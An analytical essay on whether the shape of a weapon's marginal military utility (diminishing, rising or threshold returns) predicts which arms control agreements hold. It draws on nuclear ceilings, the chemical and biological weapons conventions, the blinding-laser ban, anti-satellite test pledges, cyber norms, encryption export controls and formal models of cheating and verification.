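# Does the Shape of a Technology's Marginal Military Utility Predict Arms Control Success?

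## Marginal military utility, its shapes, and what counts as success

Arms control is agreement among states to limit the development, testing, production, deployment or use of weapons (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Is Arms Control?*). Some limits have held and others have collapsed. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons that blind people permanently, and armies have so far kept to the ban. In 2015 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed norms against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure through computer networks, but several governments have continued to cause such damage.

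According to one explanation, arms limits hold where extra capability soon adds little military value and fail where it keeps adding more. Rival explanations emphasize verification, the balance of power, or stigma, a shared judgement that a weapon is illegitimate however useful it is. Others focus on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely a state's forces and economy use it (integration).

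### Level and shape

Marginal military utility is the military benefit a state gets from one more step in the quantity or quality of a capability. "Marginal" is used here in the economic sense, referring to the next unit, but writers on arms control often use it in the ordinary sense of "slight". For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) uses "only marginal military value" to describe weapons of little use.

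Let U(x) be the total benefit a state gets from x units of a capability. The marginal utility of the next unit is U(x + 1) − U(x). The level of utility is U(x) itself, and the shape is how marginal utility changes as x grows.

How valuable a weapon is (its level) doesn't determine whether each additional unit adds more or less than the last (its shape). Suppose the first three units of weapon A are worth 100, 10 and 1 points to an army, and the first three units of weapon B are worth 1, 2 and 3. Weapon A is far more valuable, but an army with two units of it has little reason to build a third, while an army with two units of weapon B has more reason to build a third than it had to build the first.

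Most published comparisons of arms control cases rate a weapon's overall military utility. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit, and they count a weapon as valuable if it is effective, does something no other weapon can do, or gives a decisive advantage. They also review two earlier lists of factors, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, and report that effectiveness is arguably the most important item on both. None of this work shows how a weapon's utility changes as a state acquires more of it. Even if states give up useless weapons and keep useful ones, we still don't know whether a very useful weapon with fast-falling returns is easier to limit than a moderately useful one with rising returns.

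### Diminishing, rising and threshold returns

Returns diminish when each further step adds less military benefit than the one before. If a gun crew has an even chance of destroying a bunker with each shot, the first shell adds 50 percentage points to the chance that the bunker is destroyed, the second adds 25 and the third 12.5. After seven shells the chance is above 99 per cent, and an eighth adds less than half a percentage point.

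Returns rise when each further step adds at least as much as the one before. For example, two radios give one link between units, three radios give three links, and four give six, so the nth radio adds n − 1 links. If every link is equally valuable, the tenth radio adds nine times as much value as the second. The definition also covers constant returns, as when each new supply truck carries the same load to the front as the last.

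With a threshold return, most of the benefit comes at one point. Tanks cannot cross a river on a military bridge that reaches only nine-tenths of the way. The last section supplies nearly all the value, and sections beyond the far bank add none. Ground-launched anti-satellite missiles have a similar threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju give the rule of thumb that a missile can typically lift a payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range. By that rule, a missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres could not reach a satellite at 900 kilometres, but one with a range of 2,000 kilometres could.

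Real capabilities mix these shapes. As more radios and trucks are added, operators eventually talk over one another and the trucks jam the road. A claim that a technology has rising returns therefore means little without the range over which they rise and the current positions of the relevant states within that range.

Governments may also misjudge the curve when they sign. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that delegates at The Hague in 1907 banned the bombing of undefended cities without foreseeing how weak air defences would prove. Nor did anyone know the relative military advantages and drawbacks of poison gas before the First World War. Anyone testing the shape explanation has to specify whether they are using the curve that states expected or the one they later discovered.

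### What the horizontal axis can measure

The number of weapons is the obvious variable to plot military utility against, but quality is another. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which froze their launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) note in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the agreement did little to restrict improvements in quality, and both sides could go on increasing their nuclear capabilities. A curve can flatten along one axis while it climbs along another, so a limit on the first may only shift effort to the second.

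Marginal military utility can also be assessed test by test. The United States, Russia, China and India have each shot down at least one of their own satellites with a missile. Korda and Raju argue that such tests have limited military utility, which is a judgement about its level. Judging its shape would require knowing how much a country learns from its third test after the second. Testing also creates debris, a harm that is separate from the military utility of testing. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) puts the debris at 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

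For encryption the natural axis is key length, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker must try. For artificial intelligence (AI) it may be the computing power used to train or run a model. Any claim that returns to computing power are rising or diminishing has to specify the unit, because the choice of scale can change the answer. Suppose military benefit rises by one point with every tenfold increase in computing power. Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 adds a point, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000. Returns are steady per tenfold increase but fall steeply per chip, since each chip added in the second expansion contributes a tenth as much as each chip added in the first.

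### Kinds of limit

A ban on possession sets the limit at zero and also covers the steps that lead to possession. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid their members to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons.

A ban on use does not limit stockpiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical and bacteriological warfare, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if another state broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use such weapons first. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) also bans use. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. It forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone, but not to build or keep them. Lamberth and Scharre observe that the protocol sets no cap on a laser's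 power or any other technical feature, and defines the banned weapons by their purpose. That makes the protocol hard to explain by the shape of marginal utility, because purpose has no increments against which to plot military utility.

A ceiling lets each side keep some of the capability. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the number and size of warships. New START was the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. It expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*).

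A limit on testing restricts neither the weapon itself nor its use in war. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to test missiles that destroy satellites. According to the Lowy Institute's October 2026 article *Golden Dome*, about three dozen countries have since made the same pledge, and the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against. The pledge covers no other kind of test. In October 2026 China fired a weapon from an orbiting satellite, apparently to test missile defence. Citing Reuters, Altman (2026), in *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, describes an attempt to shoot down a missile launched from Earth and adds that it is unclear whether the test worked. The American pledge would not cover such a test even if China had joined it.

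Under export denial, by contrast, states that have a technology agree not to sell it to states that lack it, and the burden falls on the outsiders. Scharre and Lamberth describe several of these regimes as "security cartels", since the members keep the technology and the military advantage it gives them. Their examples include the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which covers conventional arms and technologies with both civilian and military uses. They set apart the Australia Group, which restricts exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons, because states have already agreed to give those weapons up.

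An export control is therefore not mutual restraint. A supplier has its own reasons to keep the control, and although it loses sales, it gives up little military capability. The control's success depends largely on how hard it is for outsiders to build the technology themselves or buy it elsewhere. A failed export control is therefore weaker evidence than a failed ceiling about when rivals will restrain themselves.

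### What counts as success

Whether people call arms control a success depends partly on what they want from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, separates three aims: disarmament, a stable balance in which neither side gains by attacking, and advantage over a dangerous rival. The naval treaties between the world wars allowed Japan six tons of warship for every ten allowed to Britain or the United States. That ratio could please someone who wanted to hold Japan back but disappoint someone who wanted disarmament. It is also hard to judge whether a limit made war less likely, because scholars disagree about what causes war. A limit's effect on the behaviour of the states under it is easier to judge, and there are three ways to measure it.

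Compliance is the simplest measure of success. Scharre and Lamberth count a limit as successful when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, and they treat success as a matter of degree because almost every agreement has some violators. But compliance is often hard to observe. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight, not even a duty to report. If no violations are recorded under such an agreement, that may only mean that nobody checked.

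A high rate of compliance can also mean that the limit required very little. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign and tend to avoid those they expect someone to break.

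Their remedy is to measure depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent, a threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut. A cut of about 37 per cent needs a threat of permanent retaliation, and no threat will protect a deeper one. Shallow agreements therefore appear successful with hardly any enforcement. One of their examples of a shallow agreement is SALT II, signed in 1979, which required real reductions in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned.

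Depth is hard to measure because it depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues hesitate to judge the depth of the 1991 START agreement for this reason. It cut warheads by 40 per cent, which was a lot compared with Soviet plans, but the political system behind those plans soon ceased to exist.

Blinding lasers pose a milder version of the problem. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, carried a report that the weapons were on the verge of large-scale production before the ban. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, an American delegate told a preparatory meeting nine months earlier that such a protocol was not advisable. Both accounts suggest that states gave up something they might otherwise have had, but how much they gave up is less certain because the ban still allows lasers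 that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

The last measure is whether the limit survives a crisis or a war. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, and for a while they bombed only military targets. Anyone scoring that limit in July 1940 would have called it a success. In August, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended when Hitler ordered the Blitz.

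Many limits have never faced such a moment, and they belong in a separate class from limits that faced one and held. Expiry is harder to score. New START expired under its own terms, so its lapse is not a violation, and what the United States and Russia build without it will be better evidence.

### The six regimes

| Regime | Date | Type of limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1925; 1993 | Ban on use, then on possession | Most states comply; Syria gassed its own people |
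| Biological weapons | 1972 | Ban on possession | Most states appear to comply; the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 (in force 1998) | Ban on use and transfer | Has held so far |
| Anti-satellite tests | 2022 | Voluntary limit on destructive missile tests | About three dozen states have pledged; Russia and China voted against |
| Cyber norms | 2015 | Voluntary limits on use | States endorse the norms, and some keep attacking protected targets |
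| Encryption export controls | Cold War to 2000 | Export denial | The United States dropped most of the controls in 2000 |

Scharre and Lamberth rate the blinding-laser ban as successful and the chemical and biological conventions as generally successful with some exceptions. That rating is generous to the biological convention, since the Soviet Union violated it while serving as one of its three official custodians. They also rate the unwritten restraint on anti-satellite weapons between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s and 1980s as successful, though now under threat. That rating does not cover the 2022 pledge, which is newer and narrower. The United States had run no destructive test since 2008, so on the measure of depth, the pledge has so far required little change in its behavior. Their list does not include cyber norms or encryption.

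## The view that limits hold where extra capability adds little

The best-documented case of diminishing military returns comes from American planning for nuclear war. Robert McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, said that the United States deterred nuclear attack through "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. Unlike most military aims, this one has an upper limit. A country has only so many big cities, and once enough warheads would survive a first strike to destroy them, any more could only hit smaller targets. If two rivals both reach the point where extra warheads add little, neither loses much by agreeing to stop there.

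### Assured destruction

Analysts in McNamara's department estimated how much damage a given number of warheads would do. Two of them, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, published the estimates in 1971, and the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* repeats them. A hundred one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people (15 per cent of the population) and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent and destroy 72 per cent, so doubling the attack adds only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage. Enthoven and Smith added that returns at higher levels would diminish sharply compared with the cost.

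Officials decided that the power to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry would be enough to deter Moscow. About 200 warheads could do that much damage. The threshold was a judgement, and it changed over time. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) that McNamara had started with 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry.

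The exact points on the curve are uncertain. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate that 100 warheads would destroy 59 per cent of industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, several times the number they needed to deliver on either set of figures.

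A technology can have high military utility even when adding more of it brings little further benefit. Nuclear weapons were extremely valuable to the United States, but adding one more warhead to 2,200 increased its power to retaliate by almost nothing.

### Parity and the SALT ceilings

*An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) sets out the argument that supporters of arms control built on this curve, then turns to its weaknesses. If each side can destroy the other after being attacked, a lead in numbers is worth little, so both can accept rough parity. Carl Kaysen argued in 1968 that the power to retaliate stayed the same whether the United States had twice as many missiles and bombers as the Soviet Union, the same number or fewer. A government also doesn't have to match every move its rival makes. A small deployment by the rival leaves the government's power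 to retaliate intact, so it can wait to see what the rival builds instead of building to meet forecasts.

According to this argument, states give up little by accepting a high ceiling. A state with 2,000 warheads would gain little from one more, and has little to fear if its rival builds one in secret.

Missile defences complicate the argument. If a rival can shoot down half the incoming warheads, a state needs twice as many to do the same damage, so its curve flattens later. Kaysen warned that anti-missile systems and missiles with several accurate warheads would both make agreement harder. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences, alongside the SALT freeze on launchers. Together the agreements fit the view well because they set ceilings far above what retaliation required and limited the defences that would have made extra warheads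 more useful.

A belief in diminishing returns did not lead everyone to arms control, however. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, wrote that "the law of diminishing returns applies to strategic missiles". He still defended American superiority, because successive presidents had found it valuable for peace. By 1969 he was using the same idea to argue that the arms race had reached a stalemate and that new weapons would bring neither side a political advantage.

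Diminishing marginal utility did not determine the size of the US arsenal either. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles when the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. According to Bundy, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk, McNamara chose a number large enough for Congress to accept, and he could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. The two superpowers produced more than 100,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

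### Warheads aimed at other warheads

One reason for those numbers is that planners aimed warheads not only at cities but also at the enemy's missiles, bombers and command posts, a strategy known as counterforce. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, points out that the list of cities is more or less fixed, while the enemy can change the list of military targets. It can dig more silos or build stronger ones. A missile that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds of pressure per square inch would probably fail against one built to withstand 2,000. Early on, McNamara considered a strategy of striking Soviet forces, but the more of them the United States could destroy, the more the Soviet Union could be expected to build.

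The 1960s damage estimates can illustrate why the returns to counterforce have a different shape. Suppose they applied to a country trying to protect itself by destroying its enemy's warheads before launch. Cutting the number that get through from 200 to 100 would save 6 per cent of its population and 13 per cent of its industry. Destroying the last 100 as well would save another 15 per cent of its population and 59 per cent of its industry. Returns therefore rise for a state that wants to disarm its enemy, although the same damage curve gives falling returns to a state that wants to retaliate.

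So the prediction depends on which task governments care about. According to Leitenberg, American war plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s, even while McNamara was describing deterrence in terms of cities and factories. Boylan and colleagues found no published Soviet work on strategy that set out anything like assured destruction. They also cite a former Hungarian ambassador's account of the Cuban missile crisis, in which Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, told allied ambassadors that Moscow had sent the missiles partly to change the balance of power between the two blocs.

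American strategists disagreed about whether an advantage in counterforce was worth anything. Paul Nitze thought the Soviet Union could destroy much of the American land-based missile force with a small part of its own. Washington would then hesitate to fire back, because the Soviet Union would still have enough warheads to destroy American cities, and Moscow could use the prospect of such an attack to extract concessions in a crisis. Bundy, the physicist Richard Garwin and others replied that the attack would not succeed, and that no Soviet leader could count on the United States not to retaliate. Leitenberg found that published estimates of how well an attack would work varied enormously, and thought most of them exaggerated American losses. Bundy and Garwin seem to have the stronger argument about what would happen in a war. But a government that believes Nitze will want more warheads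 whether or not he is right, and that will determine which ceilings it accepts.

### Nuclear ceilings after New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. It also limited each country to 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. According to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the total limit was meant to prevent breakout, since a state with many spare launchers could quickly put them into service.

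Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 and stopped exchanging data. American officials still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although they thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. This is good evidence for the view, because Russia did not think it worthwhile to go far past the limits even though relations were terrible and the treaty's reporting system had stopped working. However, American satellites would probably have noticed a big build-up, so fear of detection may also explain Russia's restraint.

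New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its main limits for another year, but that Donald Trump declined. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends that decision, arguing that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty and that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

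Both former treaty partners could expand their deployed arsenals quickly by "uploading", or putting stored warheads on missiles and bombers they already have. The United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800, though this would take considerable time and money. FAS estimates that it could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Filling every submarine missile would add 800 to 900, but crews would then have to fire the maximum load each time, so past a certain point an extra warhead makes the submarine less useful. Bombers are the quickest option, since crews could load hundreds of weapons within days or weeks.

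FAS estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals might nearly double if both uploaded everything they could. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) puts the maximum increase for Russia lower, at 60 per cent. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, Balzer (2026) argued in late October that the Trump administration would be right to upload.

Diplomacy has not produced a new ceiling. In September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News, "You only need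 about ten", and then said that deep cuts would be hard for him. China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes.

As China's arsenal grows, American planners still need only a few hundred surviving warheads per country to retaliate against Russia and China, but counterforce requires more warheads for every new Chinese silo. If retaliation matters most, the United States and Russia should upload few warheads now that they are free to do so, and a rush to double their arsenals would count heavily against the view. Outsiders will find it harder to tell which is happening because the two sides no longer declare official figures under the treaty.

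### Military value in studies of other weapons

Comparative studies of arms control also give military value a leading role, but alongside other factors. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, Watts considers six features of a weapon: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armed forces have deployed it, whether ordinary military medicine can treat its wounds, how much it disrupts society or the military balance, and its notoriety. Weapons that give unprecedented access to enemy targets tend to resist regulation. Crootof lists eight factors that concern bans in particular, including whether a weapon has proved useful, whether it is the only means to some military end, how clear the ban is, and which countries support it.

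Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", meaning the suffering, indiscriminate harm or instability it causes. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as effective. Most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. But they think a useful weapon can also be banned, and gas is their example. The threat of gas alone forces soldiers to wear masks that restrict their breathing, vision and aim. If only military value mattered, they argue, far more states would use it.

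All three accounts rate how useful a weapon is overall, rather than how much each additional unit adds. Crootof comes closest to a claim about the margin by asking whether a weapon is the only means to some end, since the first unit of a weapon with a good substitute adds little. But the answer doesn't show how much a tenth unit would add, so it doesn't indicate where a ceiling could go.

### When cheating pays

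A simple model clarifies the difference between bans and ceilings. Suppose two states have agreed on a limit and one is thinking of cheating. Cheating gains it g in each of the T periods before the other state finds out. After that, it loses L per period forever, compared with what it would have had under the agreement. It also values the future less than the present, so it multiplies gains and losses one period away by a discount factor d, those two periods away by d², and so on.

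The gains from cheating add up to g(1 + d + … + d^(T−1)), which equals g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d). The losses add up to L·d^T/(1 − d). The state complies if the gains are no bigger than the losses. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives the condition:

g(1 − d^T) ≤ d^T·L

If d = 0.9, T = 2 and L = 1, then d^T is 0.81 and the largest tolerable g is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. If detection takes ten periods instead of two, d^T falls to about 0.35 and the largest tolerable g to about 0.54.

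On a levelling curve, where x units of a capability are worth 100(1 − 2^−x), each unit adds half as much as the one before, as with the shells fired at the bunker. On a rising curve, where x units are worth 2^x, each unit adds twice as much as the one before.

| Curve | Step beyond the limit | Gain (g) | Detection in 2 periods | Detection in 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 5 to 6 | 1.6 | Holds | Fails |
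| Levelling | 0 to 1 | 50 | Fails | Fails |
| Rising | 0 to 1 | 1 | Holds | Fails |
| Rising | 5 to 6 | 32 | Fails | Fails |
| Rising | 0 to 6 | 63 | Fails | Fails |

With quick detection, the levelling curve supports a ceiling of 5 units but not a ban. The ceiling is safe even against a large breakout, because all the units above 5 add only 3.1 in total. On the rising curve, a ban survives if a cheat can take only one or two steps before the other side responds. Three steps would gain the cheat 7, which is enough to break the ban.

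If detection is slow, a ceiling of 5 fails even when the curve levels off. The two sides could fix this by raising the ceiling to 8, where everything above the limit is worth only 0.4. Raising the ceiling doesn't help on the rising curve, because it makes the next step more tempting. The time to detection matters as much as the curve in these examples, which is why a rival account puts verification first.

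The numbers are illustrative and rest on the strong assumption that L is fixed. Often the punishment for building more weapons is that the other side builds more too. If returns have levelled off, the rival's extra weapons may do the cheater little harm, so L may be small in the same cases where g is small. If the loss always equals the gain (L = g), g cancels out of the condition and the agreement holds whenever d^T is at least one half. With d = 0.9, cheating must then be detected within six periods, whatever the shape of the curve. Shape matters in this model only if the punishment does not rise and fall with the gain from cheating. Losing trade or a valuable political relationship might meet that requirement better than a matching build-up would.

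Where extra capability adds little, high ceilings are more likely to hold than bans. A ban is likely to hold only if even the first unit is worth little and breaking out is unattractive. A state that breaks out from zero gains the total value of everything it can build before the other side reacts. Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth rate something close to this total when they judge a weapon's overall value, so overall value is a reasonable guide to whether a ban will hold. The shape of marginal utility should help most with ceilings, where overall value can mislead badly. Nuclear weapons have very high overall value, yet the ceilings on them lasted for decades.

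### What formal models add

The condition above belongs to a family of models that treat arms control as a repeated game, in which each side cooperates as long as the other does. George Downs and David Rocke's 1990 book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* is a well-known example. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that such games leave out the basic facts that weapons pile up over time and that a state can use them to attack.

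His own model includes both. In its simplest version, a state wins a war if it has at least m times as many arms as its opponent, and each state can build one unit per period. If both have a units and only one builds another, that state still cannot win as long as a + 1 is less than m × a. The two states are stable once a is greater than 1/(m − 1). One unit each is enough if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, but they need three each if m is 1.5 and eleven each if m is 1.1. Hidden building also raises the stable level. With m at 1.5, a state that could add four units before anyone noticed would raise it from three to nine.

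This supports the case for high ceilings, since one hidden missile matters much more when the ceiling is two than when it is two hundred. It also suggests that the treaty may do less than it seems to, because the states in Fearon's model build up to the stable level and then stop without any agreement. A ceiling at that level requires no extra restraint, and a lower one gives each state a reason to break out and attack. The states may also fight at the start if the build-up would cost too much. In a richer version of the model, where extra arms raise the chance of victory gradually and with diminishing returns, the stable level is higher when states are greedier for territory, when war costs less, when attackers have the advantage and when monitoring is poor.

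Andrew Kydd's models are less useful here. They let states arm and attack but, as Fearon notes, they have only one round of arming, and they focus mainly on what arming reveals about a state's intentions.

In Fearon (2018), *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, arms also help a state get its way in disputes without a war, so extra weapons may keep some value after deterrence is secure. States can cooperate by limiting arms, but if they cut too far, one of them would rather attack. Deterrence makes this harder to avoid, because the cost of arming makes peace less attractive to a state, and the other side then needs more arms to deter it from attacking.

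Other models contradict the usual assumptions about what makes war more likely. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends Fearon's model and finds conditions in which a greater advantage for attackers leads to better outcomes. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some disarmament races can end in war, which would be another reason to prefer high ceilings to deep cuts. *Arms Races and War Initiation* argues that their result depends on questionable assumptions about what starts or deters a nuclear attack. Together, the models give qualified support to high ceilings, but they don't show that diminishing returns are enough to produce or sustain a treaty.

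### Predictions for the six regimes

The shape of a technology's marginal utility should matter most for mutual ceilings on arsenals, but none of the six regimes compared here is one. The view's predictions for them therefore depend largely on what a state would gain from its first step past the limit. Evidence against the view would be a ban that lasted even though that step was valuable and hard to detect, or a limit that collapsed even though that step was worth almost nothing.

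| Regime | What the next step is worth | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Little against troops with protective gear, more against people without it | The ban holds between well-equipped armies and fails against victims who cannot protect themselves or retaliate |
| Biological weapons | Depends on what a state expects from its first usable weapon | The ban holds only among states that expect very little, since secret work can go on for a long time |
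| Blinding lasers | Little, because lasers that dazzle temporarily do much of the same job | The ban holds |
| Anti-satellite tests | A lot until the missile works, then little | States with a working missile stop testing, and states without one resist |
| Cyber norms | A steady amount, because each intrusion can reach a new target | The norms fail |
| Encryption export controls | A lot until the key is too long to break, then almost nothing | In its simple form, the view predicts that the controls hold |

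Russia's and China's votes count against the anti-satellite prediction. Both countries have shot down satellites, so they should have little to lose by giving up such tests, yet both voted against the UN resolution that backed the pledge.

The simple version of the view and the worked example lead to different conclusions about encryption. Returns to key length clearly level off, which should make a limit easy to keep. But a limit can be set where returns are still rising steeply, and then the next few increases in key length are worth a great deal to anyone it restricts. The worked example also fits export controls poorly, because they are not mutual restraint. The pressure on the exporting government came from companies that wanted to sell stronger products and customers who wanted to buy them.

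## Rival views: verification, stigma and the balance of power

Some cases look strange if governments care only about what one more weapon would add. One rival view explains them by verification (whether each side can check on the other without learning too much), another by stigma, and a third by which side expects to win an arms race.

### Too little inspection or too much

In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree to build fewer weapons and save the money, since they could do so without changing the balance of power between them. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a government that wants to be trusted can open its bases and factories to inspectors. They therefore ask why governments so often refuse inspections.

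They argue that inspectors learn more than they came to check. A team looking for banned missiles at a military base may also find out how best to attack the base, or what other weapons it holds. The inspected state must therefore reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack or outbuild it. If catching cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal.

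They work this out in a model with two states. In each period one of them can try to build a new weapon at a cost of k, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. Everyone learns of a success. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability t. Let G be what the builder gains from having the weapon, compared with what it gets if the other side catches and punishes it, and let S be what the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race or a war. With a discount factor of d, a deal can hold only if:

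d[p + (1 − p)t]S ≥ dpG − k

The right-hand side is the expected gain from one attempt at cheating. On the left, S is the largest reward for compliance that the other state can offer and then withdraw, and the bracket is the chance that the attempt is discovered.

Suppose d = 0.9, p = 0.1, k = 1 and S = 20. If G is 20, the deal holds without monitoring, because losing the reward once the weapon appears is enough of a punishment. The chance of detection in each period has to be at least 5 per cent if G is 40, and at least 27 per cent if G is 80.

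Military utility enters the model through G. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, which agrees with the utility view's case for high ceilings. But they conclude that if inspections revealed nothing else, states could agree to limit any weapon, however decisive. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would arm no faster than it would have without a deal, and its rival would start responding just as soon. Signing would leave neither side weaker, and both would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

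The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to build or easy to mistake for civilian equipment, because inspectors have to look harder for them. To verify a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in the core of a nuclear weapon, inspectors would visit a few large plants. To verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases, because states can do the work quickly and disguise it as testing of ordinary explosives. The trade-off is also worse for secretive governments that keep the relevant work inside their armed forces. They have more to lose from an inspection than governments whose private companies do the work under scrutiny from a free press.

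### Inspections in Iraq and at missile factories

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing international inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. At the same time, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so he could not have proved that he had disarmed without showing his enemies how he protected himself.

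Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the claim about inspections, since he and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The claim about the war is more speculative. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so full inspections would have had to continue indefinitely, and the United States would have had to want a deal with a government it was trying to remove.

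The United States and the Soviet Union overcame the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were small and mobile enough to evade satellite detection, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes.

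In the second round of talks, from 1985, the Americans suggested access to a single production plant. A sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The deal was therefore due partly to the sensor and partly to a change of mind in Moscow.

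Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects to starting with verification because both sides must first be open to a deal. Coe and Vaynman assume that some bargain would leave both sides better off. If one side thinks it can win, or wants something no treaty can give it, better inspections will not help.

### Distinguishability and integration

In a 2023 study, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked which technologies make the trade-off worse. Nearly every military technology has a civilian counterpart, and they classified technologies by two features of that relationship, distinguishability and integration.

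How easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones depends on what it looks like, whether both versions go through the same development, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. When the two uses look alike, the other side needs more information to catch a violation.

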